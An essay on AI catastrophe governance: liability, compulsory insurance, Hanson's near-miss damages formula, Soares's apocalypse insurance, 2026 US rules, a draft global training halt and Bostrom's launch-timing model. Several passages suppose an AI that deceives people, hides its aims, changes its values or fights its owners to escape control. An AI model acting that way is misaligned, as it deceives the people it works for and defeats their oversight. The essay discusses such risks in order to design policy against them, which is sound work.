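A defendant who cannot pay damages in full is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the loss and y the injurer's assets. Society does best when the injurer minimises x + p(x)L, but an injurer who cares only about expected wealth minimises x + p(x)y. If y is much smaller than L, the injurer takes too little care and starts projects that are not worth their risk.

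Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster. For $1 billion it can buy containment that lowers the chance from 3% to 2%. Containment would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, so the developer ought to buy it. But even under strict liability, the developer can't pay more than the $50 billion it is worth. Containment therefore saves it only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. It would make the same choice if the disaster cost $100 trillion.

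A negligence rule, under which only careless companies pay, gives a stronger incentive here. If a court would regard containment as reasonable care, buying it removes the developer's whole expected liability of $1.5 billion, so it is worth $1 billion. But the court has to know what counts as reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that victims would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and that "don't build it" doesn't qualify under current American law.

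### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might do. The insurance would have to be compulsory because judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it voluntarily. Shavell notes that if someone with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

With full compulsory cover at a fair price, the developer in the example would pay a premium of $30 billion without containment and $20 billion with it, so it would spend $1 billion on containment. If the premium exceeded what the developer expected to earn from the system, it would not build the system.

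This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and Shavell proves that a fully insured company will then take no care. That is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured company has its own assets to lose. Insurers can easily check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its staff. An AI insurer could inspect a data centre's network connections, but it would struggle to tell whether a model had hidden aims.

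Requiring developers to hold enough assets to pay for a disaster would make it unnecessary to monitor them, but it would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Only a few very large AI companies could meet the requirement, and even they couldn't if it covered the largest disasters.

Nuclear power is a precedent for handling risks that private insurers won't fully cover. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy a set amount of insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but their liability stops there. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the government has relieved the industry of several costly responsibilities, which makes nuclear power's true cost harder to judge. A similar cap for AI would make insurance available, but developers would not bear the full cost of the catastrophes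 that worry people most.

### Charging for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried than many about a sudden AI takeover, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and have few downsides if it is low. In *Foom Liability*, he imagines an AI that improves itself very rapidly ("foom"), changes its values, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson argues that since so many things must happen to cause extinction, cases in which only some of them happen should be much more common. Heavy penalties for those near misses would give companies a reason to avoid the full disaster.

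Hanson would impose strict liability, as the law already does for dynamite and pet tigers, and require insurance. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed minimum amount and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself or stole other people's property, or its owners monitored it negligently.

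If M is $10 million and F is 4, a developer whose AI agent breaks into a company's computers and does $1 million of damage owes $11 million when none of the conditions contributed. It owes $704 million if three of them did (say, agency, wide scope and negligent monitoring), and $721 billion if all eight did. The formula's main attraction is that no one has to estimate the probability of extinction. But lawyers would fight hard over N. If a court decided that copying the victim's files was theft, that would add a fourth condition and raise the amount owed from $704 million to $2.8 billion.

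Even Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Another writer, in a response also called *Foom Liability*, at first took the scheme for a near-total ban on AGI. On reflection, the writer preferred it to any likely pause and proposed that the most ambitious labs carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

Weil reaches a similar policy through existing law. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to the compensation a victim receives. Weil would use them to charge developers for disasters that could have happened but did not. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1,000 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of causing a small, recoverable incident of the same kind. If the court adds $10 billion after the small incident, the developer faces an expected charge of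 $1 billion, equal to the risk it imposed.

This method fails when the risk is large. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same disaster, the court would have to add $10 trillion, which no company could pay, so the developer is judgment-proof again. This is partly why Weil also wants compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers could train or deploy a system only after an insurer agreed to cover it at a price they could afford.

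American law would have to change a good deal. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks the change is most likely to come through legislation. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* objects that strict liability for AI would greatly raise the cost of compensating injured people through insurance. Other scholars, including Ketan Ramakrishnan, see lawsuits as a way to fill the gap until regulators act. Weil (2024) rejects that view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

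Hanson's and Weil's schemes both depend on near misses. Weil concedes that his would work poorly if small incidents are rare, as they might be with a model that hides its aims, or if developers expect them to be rare. Developers could also learn to prevent small incidents without making a large one less likely. Weil would therefore set high punitive damages only where the precautions that prevent the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

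### Paying everyone beforehand

In 2023 Nate Soares proposed "apocalypse insurance", which doesn't depend on a near miss happening first. His argument begins with a factory whose lead dust harms a neighbour's child. A libertarian can demand that the owner pay for the damage and still believe in free markets. Some people might cause more damage than they can afford to pay for, but they can pool the risk. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth, each can contribute a tenth of their wealth, and the fund will cover the one accident they should expect.

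People who take such risks without the wealth or insurance to cover them keep the gains if things go well and leave others with the losses if they don't, and AI companies are doing this with everyone's lives. Soares regards such risk-taking as an indirect form of theft, and sees as much reason to prevent it in a free market as ordinary theft.

Ordinary insurance can't solve the problem, because an insurer would charge little for cover against the end of the world, knowing that nobody would be left to claim. Soares therefore concludes that developers must first pay each person at risk for permission to take the risk. Nozick, by contrast, would compensate some risk-takers for being stopped.

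Comparing an unpaid risk to theft persuades only those libertarians who already think that imposing a serious risk can be a wrong in itself. If someone secretly takes your savings to a casino, wins and puts the money back, most people would say that the gambler wronged you, even though you lost nothing. But a follower of Rothbard would say that the gambler took your money, while a developer whose system turns out to be safe took nothing. Walter Block, who works in Rothbard's tradition, holds that neither flights over houses nor nuclear power stations violate anyone's rights.

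Mainstream economics offers some support for charging in advance. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell finds that a government should rely on liability as fully as it can and tax risky activities only to make up for lawsuits that victims would not bring. Nobody could sue after extinction, so a tax would have to cover that risk entirely. Soares would give the money to the people at risk rather than to the treasury.

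Soares nevertheless asks states to enforce a global shutdown of advanced AI development. Soares would prefer that people refuse to trade with developers who had not paid for the risk, so that nobody would need to use force. No institution can organise such a boycott today, but states already exist and have cooperated on nuclear weapons. Soares spent years on technical safety research, concluded that it had not worked, and turned to governments as a last resort, with little confidence that they would succeed.

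### What a 1% risk would cost

Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, and each life is valued at $1 million. Each person should then receive 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, for a total of $82 trillion. At $10 million per life, which is closer to what American regulators use, the total would be $820 trillion.

One commenter on Soares's proposal calculated only about $100 billion a year, using the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 and valuing the world at twenty times its yearly output.

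| | Training-run example | Commenter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 1%, from one run | 0.38%, from all AI by 2100 |
| Value of what would be lost | $8,200 trillion | About $2,000 trillion |
| Total price | $82 trillion | About $7.6 trillion |
| Payments | One | 77 equal yearly instalments |
| Due in the first year | $82 trillion | About $100 billion |

The first figure is about 820 times the second. The higher risk accounts for a factor of 2.6, the higher value for a factor of 4.1, and spreading the payments for the remaining factor of 77. Twenty years of output is only about $240,000 per person, and the commenter called it a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life.

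The instalments make sense if the risk is spread evenly over the century, because each year's payment then covers that year's risk of about 0.005%. But if most of the risk comes from a few training runs in the next decade, most of the money would arrive too late.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. Divided among everyone alive, that is about $16 each. If a life is valued at $1 million, $16 would compensate each person for a risk of death of roughly one in 63,000.

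### Can anyone set the price?

The price depends on a probability that nobody agrees on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics' median of 0.1% would put the price at $8.2 trillion, and the worried group's 20% at $1,640 trillion. Soares suggests using prediction markets, where people bet real money on events. But someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect, so the market would tend to understate the risk unless the optimists paid the other side up front and were repaid with interest if the world survived.

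A developer short of cash might offer shares in future gains. The commenter imagined OpenAI planning to keep 10% of the universe, then paying for the risk by keeping 9% instead. One percent of the universe would be worth far more than $100 billion a year, but the offer would change nothing today and the danger would be just as great. However, refusing all such offers could block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia.

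Soares raises a better objection to shares. If a more careful developer would produce the same gains a few years later, the first developer can fairly offer only the value of having them sooner. That is a lot for people who would otherwise die in the meantime, but much less than the value of the whole future.

Some people would refuse any price. Another commenter would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but said that someone who already had $50 million would not accept it for any amount. If everyone has to agree, one such person can stop the project. The government could set a standard price instead, but that would force people to sell their safety, which a rights-based libertarian would also oppose. A standard price would also overpay some people. Bostrom's heart patient might accept the risk for nothing, or even pay to have AGI built sooner.

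Rothbard's worry about loose tests and state power also applies to the officials who would run the scheme, since anyone who wanted to suppress an activity could invent a risk and demand payment for it. Defenders can answer that charging for a real externality is legitimate as long as people broadly agree on the facts. That is a reasonable answer for lead dust, but people are far from agreeing about AI, as the 200-fold gap between the sceptics and the worried group shows. Hanson's formula leaves officials less room for abuse, since they can't charge anybody until some harm has occurred.

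An $82 trillion premium would stop the training run, as a ban would, but the developer could lower the premium by reducing the risk. A company that cut the risk from 1% to one in a million would owe $8.2 billion and could go ahead, whereas an unconditional ban would give it no reason to reduce the risk. The company would first have to convince whoever sets the price that the risk was that low, and until it did, the premium would work like a ban, as a reversed burden of proof would. If a company refused to pay and trained its system anyway, the scheme would fail unless the state stopped it by force.

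### What insurers, lawmakers and courts are doing

Courts have begun to apply ordinary liability to AI. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that by June 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI had settled claims against it, Florida had sued OpenAI, and courts had refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five complaints around the same time. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, many of the states' accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August. Liability works best in cases like these, which have identifiable victims and a defendant that can pay.

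Legislators have done less about catastrophes. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance. The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's directive on defective products does cover software, and member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) urged American lawmakers to impose strict liability for some AI harms, require insurance for some uses and allow larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

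Meanwhile, insurers are adding AI exclusions, clauses that remove AI-related losses from a policy, to more general and professional liability cover, and most clients have not checked whether theirs has one, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. But Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, as Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported. That would let it see its customers' precautions, as Shavell's model requires, though only for companies that use AI and not for those that train frontier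 models.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build an AI insurance market so that businesses will adopt the technology faster. A supporter of compulsory insurance would want the same market in order to slow down developers whose systems are too dangerous to insure.

In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and of losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The company's insurance did not even cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The price of a 1% risk to everyone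 alive is more than 50,000 times that settlement.

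## What enforcing restraint would cost in liberty

Compulsory insurance and risk premiums both require a state that can stop developers who refuse to pay. A libertarian might accept that a dangerous training run violates people's rights and still not want any government to have that power, because officials who can find and halt every large training run can use the same power for other purposes. The strength of this objection depends on how much power the state needs to enforce restraint, which varies greatly between policies.

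### From paperwork to airstrikes

American states have passed the mildest rules, and the federal government went further in 2026. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a detailed plan for a global halt.

| | Forbids | Monitors | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | Hiding serious incidents | Safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, yearly outside audits | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
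| US federal practice in 2026 | Officially nothing; in practice, releasing a top model without clearance | Models' hacking abilities, using classified tests | No published penalties, but the government has used export controls against one company |
| Global halt | Training runs above a set size, and research that would advance general AI | Chips, training code and data, and researchers | Penalties for individuals; sanctions, sabotage or airstrikes against projects abroad |

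California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These laws restrict liberty only slightly, though a rights-based libertarian can object to any law that compels a company to publish its plans. New York's top fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

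Federal oversight of frontier models is officially voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing them to other trusted partners, and nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic saw no way to comply without shutting both models down for everyone. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting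 AI Down*.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government. According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, the company added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The left-leaning Center for American Progress reported in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

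The global halt would reach much further. Scher and colleagues measure a training run by its total arithmetic operations. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and their organisation could examine the code and data. Larger runs would be illegal, with specific exceptions for uses such as medical technology. That would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

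Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a declared facility open to inspectors. The owner could still use it for approved purposes. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross either by accident.

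Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, such as better ways to train general-purpose AI. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Under their definitions, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. This presumption reverses Rothbard's rule that the accuser must prove an invasion beyond a reasonable doubt.

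### Watching chips or restricting ideas

Controls on chips can be fairly narrow today. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Very few individuals own 16 H100 chips, so the hardware rules would not affect most people at first.

However, Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. To keep the same control over what people can train, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips just as fast, from 16 to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. Barnett (2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year in *The Closing Window*. At that rate, the limit would fall below one chip in about eight months, and inspectors would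 soon have to monitor home computers.

The draft restricts research because better algorithms could force inspectors to monitor home computers too. Supporters of a long halt therefore have to choose between free research and narrow surveillance. Scher and colleagues would restrict research, which they call "normally a bad idea", because they think monitoring consumer computers would be wrong and perhaps impossible. They estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to keep track of many of them. But a ban on teaching and publishing applies to everyone who might do either, and they also estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

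In the United States, such a ban might be unconstitutional. Since 1946, the law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule violates freedom of speech.

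For AI, lawyers have focused on model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download. A research paper is much more clearly speech than a file of numbers is, so courts are most likely to strike down a restriction on publishing research, which is the restriction that keeps surveillance narrow.

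Some legislators want to limit government restrictions on computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the state to restrict people's private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Supporters see a computer as both property and a tool of expression, like a printing press. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state lawmakers, has promoted a similar text. A state law like this can't block an act of Congress or a treaty, and preventing extinction would surely count as a compelling interest. But the test is useful for any restraint, because officials would have to show that nothing narrower would work.

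### Who would hold the power

Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, warns that policymakers may replace a hypothetical existential risk from AGI with "a very real existential risk", namely authoritarian control over computing and science. Libertarians who doubt the danger from AI see even less reason to accept that trade. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Chilson (2026) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that a claim as extraordinary as theirs requires extraordinary evidence.

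The libertarian Cato Institute warned in July 2026 that the risk of retaliation is especially high for a product that creates expressive content. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, imagines a later administration asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress, which agrees with them on little else, points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election. Events that year gave these critics a concrete case. The Commerce Department issued its order in June, four months after the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic began. The Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate. But because the government kept its standards secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing an opponent.

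Another fear is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the rules for their own benefit. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in June that Trump's voluntary order might empower the industry and the White House together. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and federal agencies.

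The evidence for capture is mixed. New York's law exempts smaller developers, so its costs fall on the largest firms, and OpenAI did not want to delay its launch. The global halt could favour incumbents more than New York's law does. They could keep selling models they had already trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, while no newcomer could legally train a rival on that scale. But they would also lose their main reason for raising money, which is to build something better, so it is very unclear whether they would lobby for a halt.

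Libertarians also expect emergency powers to outlast the emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each major crisis of the twentieth century and never shrank all the way back. Export controls partly fit this pattern. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the Commerce Department has restricted exports of encryption tools for decades, later turned similar powers on surveillance vendors, and then used them to cut off a commercial AI model. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened is also hard to evaluate. If no superintelligence appears, officials can credit the ban, and they can keep contrary evidence secret on security grounds, a worry the Brownstone Institute raises in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*.

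The draft agreement limits how long emergency restrictions can last without approval, but it makes the overall halt hard to end. In an emergency, its chief administrator could immediately tighten the limits on training or research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The agreement would have no end date, and both governments would have to agree to end the restrictions, so either one could keep the halt going indefinitely, even if scientists had solved the alignment problem. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

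### World government and the vulnerable world

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, Thierer considers a global AI regulator both unwise and unlikely to work. In a blog post about the study, *New Report Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023), Thierer recalls the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life might end before the end of the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. Thierer writes that Russell was very wrong and that a world state would have brought its own existential risks.

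The example supports Thierer only in part. People survived the century, but they could have done so by luck even if the risk of nuclear war had been 30%. The nuclear powers also negotiated inspections and treaties rather than relying on unregulated competition, and they did so without merging into one state. The draft agreement is closer to those treaties than to Russell's world government. Its members would keep their own armies and laws. But they could bomb a data centre in a country that never signed, whose citizens would have no say in the rules.

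The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan made a more general version of Thierer's argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its subjects a better life, so it might last indefinitely. Caplan put the chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years at 5%, and thought that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, so its risk should be weighed alongside that of an AI takeover. Suppose a halt cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 4% but adds a 7% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the halt makes things worse. If the halt adds only a 1% chance of tyranny, it is worthwhile unless tyranny is more than six times as bad as extinction.

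Bostrom gave the best-known argument for accepting greater state power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would be one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials, for example, somebody among billions of people would have used one. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventive policing and global cooperation. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device that constantly monitors them.

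*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this weakens the case for Enlightenment values, because political liberty is defended partly on the grounds that it promotes technological progress. If progress is likely to bring disaster, that becomes a reason against liberty too. A commenter replied that Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis gives some reason for these powers, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and that he also discusses the dangers of surveillance. The author admitted that some of the essay's language was sloppy but still rejected the narrower claim.

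People can't yet train a frontier model at home the way they can make a bomb, so inspectors can watch data centres and leave ordinary people alone. This could change if algorithms improve enough, or if somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Barnett of MIRI estimates that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models. They might also have to monitor much smaller clusters and ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

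Barnett therefore wants governments to preserve the option of restraint while chips are still concentrated. A libertarian who thinks frightened governments will eventually act has a reason to accept narrow controls now, since later controls would be more intrusive. The argument is weaker for someone who expects the fear to pass. Preserving the option means building part of the monitoring system before anyone has shown that it is necessary, and governments may then use it for other purposes.

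### Predictable force and private power

Yudkowsky, who says he read the libertarian novelist Robert Heinlein as a child, acknowledges that a ban rests on force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. People who pay their taxes know that the state won't shoot them for tax evasion, but they can't be sure that bandits won't shoot them. He wants the great powers to announce that, if diplomacy failed, they would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, in the hope that nobody would then build one.

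Yudkowsky also has a rule for deciding who should regulate. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, it is a matter between them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, cities or countries can make their own laws, and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, countries need a treaty. He puts superintelligence in this last group. This is also why he thinks private violence against AI companies would be ineffective as well as immoral, since other companies would carry on.

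Predictability matters to libertarians too. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), defined the rule of law as government bound by rules that it fixes and announces beforehand, so that people can plan their lives. But a predictable law can still be unjust. Yudkowsky gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest.

The draft agreement's limit on training does well on the test of predictability, since a company can calculate the number of operations before it starts. The research restrictions do badly because a scientist may not know in advance whether a result will count as progress towards superintelligence, and the boundary could change suddenly. The order against Anthropic fails the test outright. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knows what a company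 must do to get approval.

Leaving AI unregulated might not keep people free. Scher and colleagues argue that if someone built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it and have unrivalled economic and military power. They conclude that the current path carries a greater risk of authoritarianism than their agreement. This is a serious reply to Thierer, but it applies only if someone can control a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how.

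AI can also strengthen governments long before superintelligence. In an interview with Mounk, the policy analyst Dean Ball points out that tracking one person's movements used to take more of an analyst's time than the information was worth. With millions of AI agents, tracking takes almost no analyst time, and the government needs no new legal powers to do it. But this is a better argument for limiting what governments may do with AI than for a halt. Under the draft agreement, today's models would remain in use, including by the officials who enforce it.

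### Uranium, germs and code

Libertarians have had to take positions on other dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons. Rothbard opposed almost every kind of state power, but in *War, Peace, and the State* (1963) he wanted governments to get rid of these weapons. He thought nobody could ever use them justly, because a weapon that destroys a city cannot be aimed only at aggressors.

Nuclear inspection is intensive, but most people never encounter it. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras, and the US government keeps two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. American laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff need security clearance to handle the samples. Scientists have also restrained themselves, as in 1975, when biologists at the Asilomar conference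 in California agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. A libertarian can't object to an agreement like that unless someone forces outsiders to follow it.

Until 1996 the US government classified encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Libertarians and civil-liberties groups fought these rules for limiting what programmers could publish and making it harder for people to protect their privacy, including from the state.

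AI chips, like uranium, are scarce, physical and hard to make, although chips have far more peaceful uses. Algorithms are more like encryption, since anyone who understands one can write it down and pass it on. So a libertarian who accepts inspections of nuclear plants could consistently accept inspections of large data centres, if the danger is comparable, and still reject a ban on publishing AI research.

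### The least coercive restraint that works

A restraint passes Montana's test only if no milder measure would remove the danger. A global halt passes both this test and Steel's efficiency test for precautions only if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can yet make superintelligence safe.

Even then, governments could make the halt less oppressive without weakening it much. They could inspect data centres and leave individuals alone wherever possible, publish the limits in advance, and let companies challenge decisions in court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override any order restricting a model, and wants the president's power to issue such orders to be temporary. Governments could also pay companies for any chips they take. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution already requires this.

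An expiry date is harder to combine with an effective halt. If the whole ban lapsed unless governments renewed it, a country that wanted to race could refuse to renew it and wait. As a compromise, the limit on training could stay in force until governments repeal it, while the research restrictions, which threaten free speech more, would need regular renewal.

The cost in liberty probably depends most on how long the halt lasts. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for ten years, a single H100 would need only about five hours to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. A halt of a few months could therefore leave researchers free to publish and teach, but a halt of decades would require governments to control either what people learn about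 AI or what they do with their own computers.

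## The utilitarian case counting only people alive today

A halt lasting decades could also lead to deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If an aligned superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about as many expected deaths as a 0.76% chance of extinction. A one-year pause that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused, but one in which safety research made no progress would add 62 million deaths. It makes little difference if the cures take ten years to reach everyone, because a one-year pause would still delay them by a year.

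### The 97% figure

Bostrom's heart patient will probably die within months without surgery, and the daily risk keeps rising. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk but offers many more years of life. Whether to have it, and when, depends on how fast surgeons are improving, how much better life would be afterwards and how much the patient dislikes risk. Bostrom assigns a number to humanity's equivalent of each factor.

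The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

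(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

Bostrom told a commenter on LessWrong that the figure of 1,400 was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" to show that even a high risk from AI can be compatible with a longer life expectancy. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks any sizeable risk of extinction must shorten life expectancy. But the 97% limit applies only if the alternative is never to launch, and most supporters of a moratorium want to wait instead. A patient who should accept terrible odds when the only alternative is no surgery should refuse them if he can wait for a better surgeon.

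### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model therefore lets the risk fall while people wait. It has five quantities:

- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction by which safety research reduces that chance each year, and r = −ln(1 − g) is the same rate in continuous form.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
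- t* is the number of years' delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy.

The solution is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose research reduces the risk by 10% a year, so that r is about 0.105. With an initial risk of 5%, there is no reason to wait. With 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and with 50% it is a little over nine years. In the last two cases, people should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or about 18.6%. Another year of research would then remove about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of benefiting from a successful launch, so the loss from waiting would roughly equal the gain.

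The table shows the best delay for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
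| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

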